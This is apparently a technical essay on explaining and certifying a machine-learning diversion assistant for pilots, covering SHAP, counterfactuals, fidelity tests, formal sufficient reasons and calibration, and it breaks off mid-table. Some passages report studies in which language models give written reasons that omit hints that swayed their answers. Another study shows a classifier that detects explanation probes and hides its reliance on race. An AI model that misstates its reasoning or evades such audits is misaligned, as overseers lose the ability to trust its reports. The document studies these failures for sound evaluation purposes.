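When inputs are correlated, there is disagreement about what it means for one to be "switched off". Suppose a model uses approach speed but not weight, the two have a correlation of 0.9, and both are two standard deviations above average. One version of SHAP replaces a missing input with values drawn independently of the others, so it gives weight a score of 0 and speed a score of 2. Another version estimates the missing input from those present. Given only the weight, it estimates a speed of 1.8 standard deviations above average. This leads to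 scores of 0.9 for weight and 1.1 for speed, attributing almost half of the result to an input the model never uses. The first version is closer to the model's computation, but it has to run the model on unlikely combinations, such as a heavy, slow aircraft.

Each additional input doubles the number of sets *S*, so software usually estimates Shapley values. Vinuesa and colleagues note that a gradient-based version can handle hundreds of millions of points in a fluid flow. Any estimation error is another reason the displayed value may differ from the one the definition gives.

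A counterfactual explanation gives a change to the inputs that would change the output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, find one by searching for an altered input **x**′ that makes

*λ*(*f*(**x**′) − *y*′)² + *d*(**x**, **x**′)

as small as possible. The first term penalises missing the desired output *y*′, and the second penalises moving far from the actual input **x**. For the assistant, a counterfactual might be "If the runway at A were dry, the margin would be 600 metres." Anyone can check this by running the model again with a dry runway. It would be much harder to check that no smaller change would do, because the search may have missed one. Counterfactuals also leave out a lot. Less weight or a headwind might increase the margin just as much, and the display has to choose which change to mention.

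### Two reports of a wet runway

A small example shows how correct calculations can mislead. The assistant receives two reports on runway A, one from the airport and one from an aircraft that has just landed. Let *a* and *b* equal 1 if the corresponding report is "wet" and 0 if it is "dry". The model uses the cautious rule *f* = max(*a*, *b*), so it adds 350 metres if either report is "wet". Tonight both reports are "wet", so *a* = *b* = 1.

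One simple method sets each input to 0 in turn and records how far the output falls. If the output is max(*a*, *b*) and both inputs are 1, setting either one to 0 leaves the output at 1, so both score 0. A pilot who saw these scores would wrongly conclude that the reports had no influence on the prediction, and might look for another cause of the missing 350 metres.

Shapley values do find the influence. If *a* switches on first, it raises the output from 0 to 1 and *b* adds nothing. In the other order, *b* makes the whole difference. Averaging the two orders gives each report a score of 0.5, or 175 metres. If the airport now corrects its report to "dry", the pilot would wrongly expect the landing distance to fall by 175 metres. The distance will not change until the other report changes too.

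LIME does no better if it gives equal weight to the four combinations of wet and dry. The best-fitting line is 0.25 + 0.5*a* + 0.5*b*, which is wrong by 0.25, or about 88 metres, in all four cases. The function has no single derivative where *a* and *b* are equal, so a saliency map there depends on a convention in the software.

The counterfactual "Both reports would have to change to 'dry' to remove the 350 metres" is accurate, and the pilot can use it to decide what to ask. "Either report is enough to add 350 metres" is also accurate. It gives a sufficient reason, and engineers can sometimes prove that a reason is sufficient.

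Shapley values also can't distinguish this model from quite different ones, such as a less cautious model that averages the reports or an unsafe one that adds the distance only if both are "wet".

| How the model combines the reports | Distance added when both are "wet" | Shapley value of each report | Distance added after one correction to "dry" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger value | 350 m | 175 m | 350 m |
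| Average | 350 m | 175 m | 175 m |
| Smaller value | 350 m | 175 m | 0 m |

A pilot who sees "175 metres each" has no way of knowing which row applies.

### Why no attribution method of this kind can be relied on in general

Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and colleagues (2024) proved a much more general result in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*. Their theorems cover methods that meet two conditions: the scores add up to the difference between the output and a baseline, and the scores for the sum of two models equal the sum of the scores for each. SHAP meets both conditions, and so does integrated gradients, which averages derivatives along a path from a reference input to the actual one.

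Suppose somebody uses the scores to predict whether a slight increase in an input would raise the model's output. If the model could be any member of a sufficiently rich class, such as neural networks, these predictions are not guaranteed to be better than guessing. A rule that is guaranteed to be right at least 80 per cent of the time when the output would rise can be guaranteed to be right at most 20 per cent of the time when it would not. This is because the scores depend on the model's outputs over a wide range of inputs, so a flexible model can behave very differently close to the actual input while the scores stay the same.

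This is a worst-case result, so it may not apply to a given landing-distance model. If engineers have shown that the model's predictions always rise with weight, they don't need an attribution score to know that it would predict a longer distance for a heavier aircraft. The theorem matters when engineers know little about the model and hope the scores will make up for that, which is usually why they compute them. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question, then running the model repeatedly to answer it. In the cockpit, this means changing one report to "dry" and looking at the new prediction.

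### What the fidelity tests found

Companies often need to test an explanation method on a model whose true reasons nobody knows. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Julius Adebayo and colleagues (2018) reasoned that, at a minimum, destroying what a network has learned should change the explanation. They replaced the network's trained weights with random values, layer by layer, and compared the saliency maps before and after. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. Simple gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM produced much the same maps when the upper layers were random. Those maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which outlines objects without having learned anything about them. A neat outline of a runway, for example, can therefore look like evidence that the network found the runway even when the map barely depends on what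 the upper layers learned.

Passing the randomisation test is weak evidence, because it shows only that the explanation depends on the weights in some way. Failing may not be conclusive either. Binder and colleagues (2023) argued that strong features from the lower layers still pass through randomised upper layers, so an accurate map might stay similar. The basic idea has still proved useful for newer methods. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Heap and colleagues applied it to sparse autoencoders, which break a language model's internal activity into features that people can label. Features from random networks got about the same automated interpretability scores as features from trained ones, so the scores weren't evidence that the features reflected anything the model had learned.

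Deletion tests check whether an explanation ranks the inputs correctly. Engineers remove the inputs in order, starting with those the explanation ranks highest, and measure how quickly the output changes. A steep drop supports the explanation. But an image with a grey hole in it is unlike anything in the training data, and the network may fail because of the hole. Hooker and colleagues (2019) therefore retrained the network after each round of deletion, and several popular methods then did no better than choosing pixels at random. With 90 per cent of the pixels removed at random, a retrained network still classified over 60 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly, so much of the earlier drop in performance must have occurred because the damaged images were unlike the training data.

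Retraining, however, produces a different network from the one that needs explaining, and it might rely on pixels that the original ignored. As a compromise, *F-Fidelity* (Zheng and colleagues, 2025) briefly trains a copy of the model on randomly masked inputs, so that gaps no longer disrupt its predictions, and limits how much the test removes. Zheng and colleagues tried the measure on explanations they had degraded by known amounts, and it ranked them more accurately than earlier measures did. The copy still differs somewhat from the original, so a certifier would want to see that their outputs agree on intact inputs.

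Comparing several explanation methods does little to show whether an explanation matches the model. Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 had seen methods disagree about the same prediction. Many resolved the disagreement by habit or by favouring the explanation that matched their intuition, which selects for plausibility. As the wet-runway example shows, two methods can disagree because they measure different things. Agreement can be just as misleading. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack and colleagues built a classifier that used race to classify real defendants but switched to a harmless input when it detected the artificial cases that LIME and SHAP generate. The explanations could then point to the harmless input while the decisions depended on race.

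A more informative test is to plant a known fault and see whether the explanation reveals it. In a 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues trained image models to rely on artificial signals, such as a blurred background. The explanations were poor at revealing signals that users did not already suspect, and they sometimes pointed to signals that the model did not use. A company could run the same test on the diversion assistant by training a version that wrongly predicts shorter landing distances in a tailwind. If the explanation for that version still reads "The tailwind adds 150 metres", the explanation method has failed. Revealing one planted fault doesn't guarantee that the method will reveal another.

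Vinuesa and colleagues want measures of stability as well as faithfulness. A stability measure can catch cases where two nearly identical flights get opposite explanations for no good reason, but stability can conflict with faithfulness. A message that never changes is perfectly stable even if it doesn't match the model. And if the model starts adding distance at 5 knots of tailwind, a faithful explanation has to change there too.

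### Whether good predictions can vouch for the reasons

Excellent test results do not guarantee that a model is using sound reasons. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, 2026) proves this by constructing two models that give identical outputs on all the data used for certification. One of them also responds to an input that is always zero in those data.

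In the cockpit, that input could be a switch for the anti-icing system. Suppose it was off in every recorded landing, and the faulty model takes 400 metres off the predicted landing distance when it is on. Both models then have the same accuracy, calibration (how well stated confidence matches the share of correct outputs) and coverage (how often a stated interval contains the true distance) on those landings. No statistic computed from those test results can distinguish them, but the first time a crew lands with the switch on, the faulty model predicts a distance that is 400 metres too short.

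The argument still holds if the extra input varies slightly instead of staying at zero. When the input's standard deviation was at most 0.1, the models' coverage differed by less than 0.005, while the gap in what Shakhovska and colleagues call explanation fidelity stayed near 0.4.

They use the term in an unusual way. Their measure records how sensitive the model is to each input and compares this profile with a reference profile. It is

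*F* = 1 − *D*(*φ*, *φ*₀),

where *D* is the difference between the two. This detects change in the model. It does not compare a displayed explanation with the model's behaviour, so the assistant could show a false reason for every recommendation and still score 1. If the anti-icing fault was already present when engineers recorded the reference profile, the faulty model would score 1 as well.

The pilot's explanation would not reveal the fault on an ordinary flight either. With "off" as the reference, the switch contributes nothing to the prediction in either model, so SHAP scores it 0 in both. The theorem therefore supports having developers and certifiers examine the whole model, but not the idea that explaining each output to the pilot would have caught the problem.

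Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that, under the theorem's assumptions, nobody can certify a model against such faults without access to its internal structure. The theorem assumes that the certifier has only the model's results on a fixed set of data. Someone who can choose new inputs could turn on the switch and see the distance fall by 400 metres without inspecting the model's weights. This is practical for a model with a few named inputs. For a model that processes images, any small pattern of pixels might be a hidden trigger, and there are too many patterns to test.

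The paper also proposes a "competence envelope", the set of operating conditions in which both the predictions and the sensitivity profile stay within chosen limits. It examines four kinds of stress: changing data, scarce data, deliberate contamination and limited computing resources. The predictions went outside their limit when the data changed, while the sensitivity profile went outside its limit when data were scarce or the model was compressed, which supports measuring both.

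One monitor uses only unlabelled inputs. On texts about climate change, its readings had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the model's errors up to six years later. When the system used the monitor to decide when to withhold an answer, errors fell by 28 per cent. The value of that reduction depends on how many correct answers the system also withheld. Neither figure measures whether an explanation was true, and results from climate texts may not apply to tasks such as landing aircraft.

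### Reasons written by a language model

A language model could turn the assistant's calculations into fluent sentences, or recommend an airport itself and give reasons. Its training rewards likely text and answers that people or automated graders rate highly. Such training can produce sensible explanations without checking them against the computation behind the answer. EASA places large language models under "hybrid AI", which Issue 02 does not yet cover.

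Researchers test a model's written explanation by changing something that affects its answer and checking whether the explanation mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the correct option was always "A". The models began to choose "A" when it was wrong. Only one of the 426 explanations they reviewed for such answers mentioned the pattern, and the others argued for the answer on its merits.

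Models trained to reason at length before answering explain their answers more faithfully, but still not reliably. Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2025) added hints to questions and selected the cases where the hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. The unfaithful explanations were typically longer than the faithful ones, so detail did not indicate faithfulness.

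Another test is to check for contradictions. Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) asked models whether one thing was greater than another, then swapped the two and asked again. Some models answered "yes" both times and made up a plausible argument for each answer. This happened in 13 per cent of question pairs for GPT-4o mini but only 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet therefore does very well on this measure but poorly on another. These are older models, and newer ones may disclose more, but a company would have to show this for its own model and task.

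A model's written reasoning sometimes affects its answer. Lanham and colleagues (2023) tested this by cutting the reasoning short or inserting mistakes and checking whether the final answer changed. On some tasks it often changed, which shows that the model was using the text, while on others it rarely did. Even when the text influences the answer, it may leave out another influence, such as a hint in the prompt.

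A safer design for the diversion assistant is to have ordinary software record the margins, the reports and any excluded airport, and insert these into fixed sentences. If the company wants more natural wording, a language model can rephrase the record. A separate program can then check that every number, airport and stated cause still matches, which prevents the language model from supplying the reason itself.

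### Stating reasons that somebody can check

A company can make EXP-17 much easier to meet by choosing claims that are easy to test. For example, engineers can check "With a dry runway and everything else unchanged, the prediction would be 1,600 metres" by running the model again with that one change. They can repeat the check for thousands of combinations of conditions across the operational design domain, with extra tests where the model is known to be weak. "350 of the 1,950 metres come from the wet surface" is harder to test because people can disagree about how to divide the total.

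The choice between airports needs a separate check because the landing-distance model may not have affected it if an old notice listed airport A as closed. Ordinary code applies the notice and weighs margin against flying time, so the assistant can log which step determined the recommendation. Testers can then remove the notice, run the whole assistant again, and see whether the recommendation changes as the explanation implies.

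As with the model's own error rate, if 3,000 such comparisons chosen at random from the expected flights show no mismatch, they support the claim that fewer than about 1 explanation in 1,000 is false, but not that none are. Testing alone will not establish a statement such as "Either report is enough to add 350 metres, whatever the other inputs are", because one untested combination could be an exception.

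## Explanations that can be proved

A proof can cover the combinations that testers missed. With the two runway reports, engineers can prove that either report is enough to add 350 metres by trying all four combinations of "wet" and "dry". A model with 40 yes-or-no inputs has about a trillion combinations, and one with a continuous input such as wind has infinitely many. To prove anything about such models, engineers need software that checks whole ranges of inputs at once. It most often proves that certain input values determine the output, whatever the other inputs are.

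### Sufficient reasons and minimal change sets

Let *f* be the model and **v** the inputs in the actual case. A set *S* of inputs is sufficient if

*f*(**x**) = *f*(**v**) for every permitted **x** that agrees with **v** on *S*.

The set of all inputs is always sufficient but uninformative. A sufficient reason is therefore a minimal sufficient set, meaning that if any one input is removed from it, the output could change. *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021) lists other names for the same idea, including "abductive explanation" and "PI-explanation".

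Its counterpart is a minimal change set, a set of inputs whose values can be changed to alter the output while all other inputs stay the same. No input can be dropped from the set without losing this property. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021) calls this a contrastive explanation.

Suppose a simple rule counts a runway as suitable if it is dry and long, or if it is long and the aircraft is light and has a headwind. Tonight all four conditions hold. The rule then has two sufficient reasons:

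- {dry, long}
- {long, headwind, light}

It has three minimal change sets:

- {long}
- {dry, headwind}
- {dry, light}

A short runway is always unsuitable. If it rains, the headwind and low weight still make the runway suitable, but it becomes unsuitable if the headwind is also lost.

Every sufficient reason shares at least one input with every minimal change set. If a reason had no input in common with {dry, headwind}, changing both of those inputs could change the output while leaving the reason intact, so the reason would not be sufficient. Conversely, any set that shares an input with every change set is sufficient. If it were not, some other case would match it on those inputs but have a different output, and the inputs that differed would contain a change set that shares no input with the set. Each sufficient reason is therefore a minimal set that "hits", or shares an input with, every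 change set, and each change set is a minimal set that hits every reason. Software can use this duality to compute either list from the other.

Both reasons for accepting the runway are correct, but they would affect a pilot differently. Given "Suitable because it is dry and long", a pilot who sees rain on the radar might reject the runway, although the rule would still accept it. Given "Suitable because it is long, with a headwind and a light aircraft", the same pilot would know that rain doesn't matter as long as the wind holds. A requirement that the assistant "shall show a sufficient reason" would permit either, so it has to state how the assistant chooses. Choosing the shortest reason would give the pilot the one that depends on the surface staying dry. A better rule for a diversion might be to prefer the reason whose conditions are least likely to change before landing. The assistant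 could also show a change set, such as "Unsuitable if it rains and the headwind drops", so that the pilot knows what to watch for.

Almost any change in the inputs will move a predicted landing distance by a metre or two. For models that predict a number, the definition therefore needs either a tolerance, for example that the prediction stays within 50 metres of its original value, or a yes-or-no question, such as whether the predicted distance fits on the runway.

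### How software finds a reason

The usual algorithm starts with every input fixed and frees them one at a time. Each time, it checks whether any permitted values of the freed inputs could change the output. If none could, the input stays free; otherwise the algorithm fixes it again and keeps it in the reason.

With the runway rule, suppose the software first tries to free "dry". The other three conditions are enough, so "dry" stays free. The software then has to keep all three, and it returns {long, headwind, light}. If it starts with "light" and "headwind" instead, it can free both and returns {dry, long}. A programmer who sorts the inputs alphabetically may therefore unintentionally determine which reason the pilot sees.

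The difficulty of each check depends on the model. In a decision tree, the software only has to follow the branches compatible with the fixed inputs and look for an endpoint with a different output. To find change sets, it takes each endpoint with the other output and lists the answers along the path that differ from the actual case, then discards any list that contains another. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) proves that this method finds every minimal change set in time that grows polynomially with the size of the tree. Listing all the sufficient reasons can take exponential time, because one decision can have exponentially many.

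For a neural network, each check is a verification problem of the kind that Reluplex solves. Most of these networks consist of units that pass on a positive value and replace a negative one with zero. Once it is known which units are "on", the rest is linear arithmetic, but *k* undecided units can have up to 2ᵏ on-off patterns. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Verifiers save time by calculating bounds that rule out many patterns together.

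Finding one sufficient reason takes at most one such check for each input. Finding the shortest is much harder, because the software has to search through possible sets of inputs and prove for each set that no values of the other inputs change the output. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018) places the corresponding problem in logic at the second level of the "polynomial hierarchy", a ranking of problems by difficulty in which NP-complete problems are at the first level.

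*Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) describes a practical way to use the duality to search for the shortest reason. The software collects some change sets, finds the smallest set of inputs that hits them all, and checks whether that set is sufficient. Suppose it has found only one change set, {long}. It tries {long} as the reason, and the check fails because a long, wet runway without a headwind is unsuitable. That failure reveals another change set, {dry, headwind}. The software then tries {long, dry}, which passes. No shorter reason exists, because no single input hits both change sets.

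### From a handful of inputs to thousands of pixels

Most published work uses small images. In *VeriX* (2022), Wu, Wu and Barrett explained networks that recognise handwritten digits and traffic signs. They let each freed pixel vary by up to 5 per cent for digits and 0.5 per cent for signs, and began with the pixels to which the network was least sensitive. On digits, this order gave reasons of 181 pixels on average, against 294 with a random order.

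Later methods mostly reduce the computing time that the checks take. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) merged units that behave alike to make a smaller network, and tracked the resulting error. A reason that suffices for the smaller network also suffices for the original. When a check fails on the smaller network, the software splits some of the merged units back up and tries again. This approach cut computing time by 36 to 56 per cent.

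Bassan and colleagues also checked reasons from two faster methods, Anchors and SIS, which sample altered inputs and do not prove their results. At most 25 per cent of these reasons were sufficient, and SIS produced no sufficient reasons for one set of photographs. A company therefore cannot rely on sampling if it wants to tell pilots that a reason is sufficient "whatever the other inputs are".

In *FAME*, an Airbus team and its partners (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) tried to free many pixels together by calculating a bound on the combined effect of the whole group. They could not test each pixel separately and free all those that passed, because inputs that can each be freed alone cannot always be freed together, as with "dry" and "headwind" in the runway rule. The bound is cautious, so it may keep pixels that a slower check would free, but it allowed the team to produce what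 they describe as the first explanations of this type for a ResNet, a common deep image network.

Verifiers are more likely to run out of time on larger networks. When that happens, the software has to keep the pixel in the reason, since there is no proof that the pixel can vary. The reason remains sufficient but may contain pixels that don't matter. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) ran the usual method on a digit network with about 230,000 on-off units. Over three images, it took four hours per image and kept 452 of the 784 pixels. The verifier had not found a change that would alter the output for any of the 452. De Palma and colleagues therefore label unresolved pixels separately. Their version took 74 minutes and kept 457 pixels, and it confirmed that 207 of them could help to change the output.

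The landing-distance model has few inputs, so its prospects are much better, especially if engineers restrict how the inputs combine. A neural additive model uses one small network for each input and adds up the results. Suppose such a model predicts that the aircraft will stop on runway A with 250 metres to spare. For each input, engineers work out how much the worst permitted value would lengthen the prediction:

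| Input | Extra distance at its worst value |
|---|---|
| Surface (already wet) | 0 m |
| Temperature | 40 m |
| Wind | 180 m |
| Weight | 220 m |

They can free the surface, temperature and wind together, because these add up to 220 metres. Freeing the weight as well would bring the total to 440. The current weight alone is therefore a sufficient reason, and the assistant could state, "At this weight, the predicted distance fits on runway A in any permitted wind and temperature, wet or dry." The one-at-a-time algorithm could have missed this reason if it had freed the weight first. It would then have ended with {temperature, wind}, which is also correct but longer.

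Adding up separate effects is too simple for landings, because a wet surface adds more metres for a heavy aircraft than for a light one. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) studies additive models that can also include such interactions. It proves that finding the shortest reason can be as hard as it is for an unrestricted network, even when each interaction involves only a few inputs. The problem becomes manageable again if the interactions fall into small separate groups, for example weight with surface and temperature with altitude, because the software can then treat each group as a single input.

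The tests used nine datasets with named inputs, such as loan applications and medical records. On average, the shortest explanations contained between 2 and 31 per cent of the inputs, depending on the dataset. On one credit dataset, the one-at-a-time method kept 66 per cent of the inputs, while the shortest explanations contained 31 per cent.

| Work | What the model does | Average reason | Average time |
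|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Recognises digits | 181 of 784 pixels | 3 minutes |
| Wu and colleagues | Recognises traffic signs | 357 pixels | 14 minutes |
| Bassan and colleagues | Recognises digits | 204 of 784 pixels | Stopped at 100 seconds |
| De Palma and colleagues, usual method | Recognises digits, large network | 452 of 784 pixels | 4 hours |
| Refaeli and colleagues | Predicts from named inputs, small groups of interactions | 2 to 31% of inputs | 40 seconds to 14 minutes |

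The rows are only roughly comparable, because the networks differ, and so does the amount by which freed inputs may vary. But none of these times is short enough for a pilot with a minute to decide. A company could compute reasons in advance for a grid of weights, winds and temperatures, but it would have to prove that each reason also holds between the grid points. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) acknowledges that verification does not yet scale to state-of-the-art models.

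### The logical case against Shapley values

Sufficient reasons also provide a standard for judging scores such as those from SHAP. An input that belongs to no sufficient reason belongs to no minimal change set either, so it is never needed to explain the output. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) argue that explanations should leave out such irrelevant inputs. They show that Shapley values can rank inputs misleadingly by giving weight to irrelevant inputs and too little weight to relevant ones.

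A model with two inputs is enough to see how. Automatic brakes slow an aircraft at a set rate, so using reverse thrust as well does not shorten the landing. Suppose the model predicts these distances:

| | With reverse thrust | Without reverse thrust |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic brakes on | 1,600 m | 1,600 m |
| Automatic brakes off | 1,300 m | 1,700 m |

If the automatic brakes are on and the crew will not use reverse thrust, the only sufficient reason for the prediction of 1,600 metres is that the brakes are on.

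The Shapley calculation starts from the average over all four cases, 1,550 metres. Fixing "brakes on" first raises the average by 50 metres, to 1,600, and then fixing "no reverse thrust" leaves it unchanged. Fixing "no reverse thrust" first raises the average by 100 metres, to 1,650, and then fixing "brakes on" lowers it by 50. The score for the brakes is the average of +50 and −50, which is zero. The score for reverse thrust is the average of 0 and +100, which is 50 metres. A pilot who saw these scores would wrongly conclude that the brake setting made no difference and that reverse thrust would help.

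The calculation is correct and exact. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) emphasise this in *Explainability is NOT a Game* because earlier critics had mostly blamed the software that approximates Shapley values. Better approximations will not help if the exact values can mislead.

SHAP scores divide the gap between this prediction and an average one, so a brake setting that lengthens some landings and shortens others can correctly score zero. But displaying that score as "brakes: 0 m" is misleading, because a pilot could take it to mean that the brakes do not matter. A sufficient reason, however, gives no amounts. It can establish that the wet surface matters at A without showing whether it adds 35 metres or 350, so the pilot may still need the result of rerunning the model with a dry runway.

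### What the proof leaves open

A proof of sufficiency guarantees only what the model will predict, not that the prediction is correct. If the model has wrongly learned that a tailwind shortens landings, the software may validly prove that "tailwind of 8 knots, light aircraft" is a sufficient reason for predicting a short landing, even though that prediction would be wrong.

Even the model in the proof may differ slightly from the one in the aircraft, because solvers often treat a network's calculations as exact, whereas a flight computer rounds them. An output close to a threshold could therefore fall on the other side of it in flight. Sound solving is much more challenging with rounded arithmetic, as Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026) note in *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*.

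"Whatever the other inputs are" can also include combinations that crews should never fly. When the software lets the approach speed vary, it may test a 69-tonne aircraft at 118 knots. If the model behaves oddly there, the software keeps the speed in the reason, although in practice the weight nearly determines the speed. Engineers can add rules that exclude impossible combinations. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024) finds that this greatly reduces the number of reasons for a decision, though several may remain. But a mistyped weight can produce one of the excluded combinations, and the proof then no longer applies. The assistant should show a reason only when the inputs satisfy the rules assumed in the proof.

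The opposite problem arises when freed inputs may vary only a little. Wu and colleagues found that one image of a zero needed no fixed pixels if every pixel could change by only 1 per cent, but needed more as the permitted change grew. A reason that holds for winds within 1 knot of the current value is of little use to a pilot whose wind report is 20 minutes old. The requirement has to set the permitted range because that range is part of the explanation.

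Length is the most obvious limit. Nobody can read a list of 452 pixels, and a picture of them may be hard to interpret. In VeriX, the reasons for recognising a "2" included black background pixels, because white ones there could have turned it into another digit. Wu and colleagues also explained a network that estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway from a camera on the wing. The explanation included the painted centre line and bare tarmac, where the absence of a line mattered. This makes sense once explained, but a pilot who saw bare tarmac highlighted might well think the system had gone wrong.

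Kolárik and colleagues compute explanations as formulas rather than lists of inputs. These formulas can relate inputs to one another, as in "the distance fits as long as each extra knot of tailwind comes with two tonnes less weight". Their method works on deeper networks than earlier methods of this type, but they admit that the formulas remain large and complex and need further processing before people can use them.

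### Models simple enough to read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, would avoid most of this work by using a model that people can understand directly. She argues against separate explanations partly on logical grounds. An explanation that matched the model in every case would be equivalent to it, making the original model unnecessary. A simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere, and the user cannot tell where.

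This objection only partly applies to a sufficient reason, which is true of every case it covers. But it covers only the cases that share the feature values it specifies. With an additive model, an engineer can plot the effect of tailwind over its whole range and see that the curve slopes the wrong way. To find that fault through sufficient reasons, the engineer would have to examine a landing affected by it and suspect that something was wrong.

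Rudin argues that, despite the usual objection, readable models are often no less accurate than unreadable ones on data with meaningful, named inputs, and good evidence supports her. In the pneumonia study by Caruana and colleagues, the readable model that exposed the asthma rule was slightly better at ranking patients by risk than a random forest, a large collection of trees that nobody can read. Rudin and her colleagues used a list of three short rules about age, sex and previous offences to predict whether defendants would be arrested again, and it did about as well as the commercial system COMPAS.

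Refaeli and colleagues report, however, that their models with interactions are considerably more accurate than purely additive ones. On data about bicycle hire, accuracy rose from 91.6 per cent with interactions between two inputs to 93.0 per cent with interactions between four. A person can read a chart of how weight and surface combine, but can hardly read one with four inputs. The larger interactions also made the proofs harder, and the software could no longer finish every case.

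For the diversion assistant, the company can choose between a readable model and a neural network by building both and testing them on the same landings. If the requirement allows large errors in at most 1 per cent of landings, and the readable model makes them in 0.9 per cent and the network in 0.7 per cent, the network's extra accuracy hardly justifies using a model that nobody can inspect. If the readable model makes them in 1.4 per cent instead, it fails the requirement, and its clarity doesn't make up for that.

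Readable models can still need explanations. A tree with 500 endpoints is hard to read in practice, and even one path through a small tree can mislead by including unnecessary conditions. A tree for the runway rule might test the headwind, then the weight, then the length, then the surface. A heavy aircraft with a headwind would reach "suitable" after all four tests, but only "long" and "dry" matter. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) notes that the number of unnecessary conditions can grow without limit as the number of inputs grows. Software can remove them quickly by computing a sufficient reason, so readable models and computed explanations work well together.

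The strongest objection to Rudin's proposal concerns images and raw sensor data. The brightness of one pixel means nothing by itself, and no short list of rules about pixels can find a runway reliably. In response, Rudin's group built networks that compare parts of a new image with typical parts of training images, so that the explanation reads "this looks like that". Chen and colleagues (2019) found that this reduced accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points on a test with bird species. But the network still determines which parts count as similar, and a reader can see both pictures without knowing why they matched. Hoffmann and colleagues (2021) showed that small changes to an image, which people barely notice, could make the network match completely different parts.

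Designers can often limit how much of a system is uninterpretable. For example, an image network could classify a runway as wet or dry from camera images, and an interpretable model could then calculate the landing distance from that classification and the other inputs. A proof about the second model would take the runway's condition as an assumption. The pilot cannot check how the network classified the runway, but can check the result by looking out of the window or asking the tower.

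## What a stated confidence guarantees

A neural network that classifies a runway as wet from camera images might output a confidence of 87 per cent. A pilot would probably take this to mean that the network is right in about 87 of every 100 such cases, but its designers may never have checked whether this is true.

EASA's objective EXP-04 calls for "an indication of the level of confidence" in the learned model's output, based on actual measurements or on quantified uncertainty. Under EXP-07, the system should monitor whether that confidence stays within a specified level, and under EXP-08 the results should be included in the recorded data. EASA's suggested means of compliance for EXP-07 mostly repeats EXP-04. The system should compute a level of confidence and include it in explanations as needed. EASA sets no threshold and does not define what a figure such as 90 per cent must mean. A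 company could therefore display a number that has no known relation to the error rate.

Both objectives concern the learned model's output, which in the diversion assistant is a predicted landing distance. The assistant's recommendation depends on the predictions for Airports A and B and on how it weighs flying time, so a confident prediction for B does not make B the right choice.

### Noise and ignorance

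A predicted landing distance can be wrong because landings vary or because the model has learned too little. Two crews can land the same type of aircraft at the same weight in the same wind and stop 100 metres apart because one braked more gently. If the model has no input for braking, more recorded landings will not remove this uncertainty, which engineers call aleatory. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. If the data contain few heavy landings on hot, wet runways, the model's predictions may be badly wrong in those conditions, and recording more such landings would improve them.

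If the two kinds of error are independent and have standard deviations of 60 and 80 metres, the combined standard deviation is √(60² + 80²) = 100 metres. Unlimited data would reduce it only to 60 metres. The pilot mainly needs the total, but engineers also need the breakdown to decide whether to collect data from more landings or add an input such as the brake setting.

A trained model normally gives the same output for the same input, so running it again does not help measure its uncertainty. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) suggests combining several models or adding noise to the input. Suppose five models predict between 1,590 and 1,610 metres for an ordinary landing, and between 1,500 and 1,900 for an unusual one. The wider spread is a sign of greater uncertainty. Agreement is weaker evidence that the predictions are reliable,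 because all five models may have learned from data with the same gap.

Errors caused by a lack of similar training data also tend to persist. As Cima and colleagues note, a camera model that is wrong on one frame for this reason is likely to be wrong on the next. Averaging 20 frames removes more than three-quarters of the independent noise but does not reduce an error that all 20 share.

### From a network's score to a probability

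Most classification networks compute a number for each class and then apply the softmax function, which turns the numbers *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on into positive shares that add up to 1:

*pᵢ* = exp(*vᵢ*) / Σⱼ exp(*vⱼ*).

If the numbers for "wet", "dry" and "icy" are 2, 1 and 0, the share for "wet" is 67 per cent. Doubling all three numbers raises it to 87 per cent. If engineers doubled the network's numbers for every image, it would classify every image as before, so its accuracy would stay the same while its stated confidence rose.

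A confidence score only works as a probability if it is calibrated, meaning that outputs given with confidence *p* are right in a share *p* of cases. Cima and colleagues report that researchers found neural networks tended to be well calibrated in 2005, but that newer and larger ones no longer were by 2017. Engineers can often correct the scores after training. Platt scaling, for instance, rescales them with a simple formula fitted to examples that the network did not train on. The correction may fail in conditions that differ from those examples.

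A predicted distance does not come with a score. If training goes perfectly, a model trained to minimise squared error will predict the average distance for the given inputs, which an aircraft may well exceed about half the time. Engineers can instead train a model to predict a distance that 95 per cent of landings would stay within. The mathematical justification again holds only if training is perfect, so they have to check the result on new landings.

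### Measuring calibration

Suppose the assistant outputs the probability that the aircraft will stop on a given runway. To test these probabilities, engineers take 1,000 recorded landings that were not in the model's training data and pair each with a runway length, deliberately choosing some lengths that are too short for the aircraft to stop.

| Stated probability of stopping | Landings | Stopped within the length | Actual share | Gap |
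|---|---|---|---|---|
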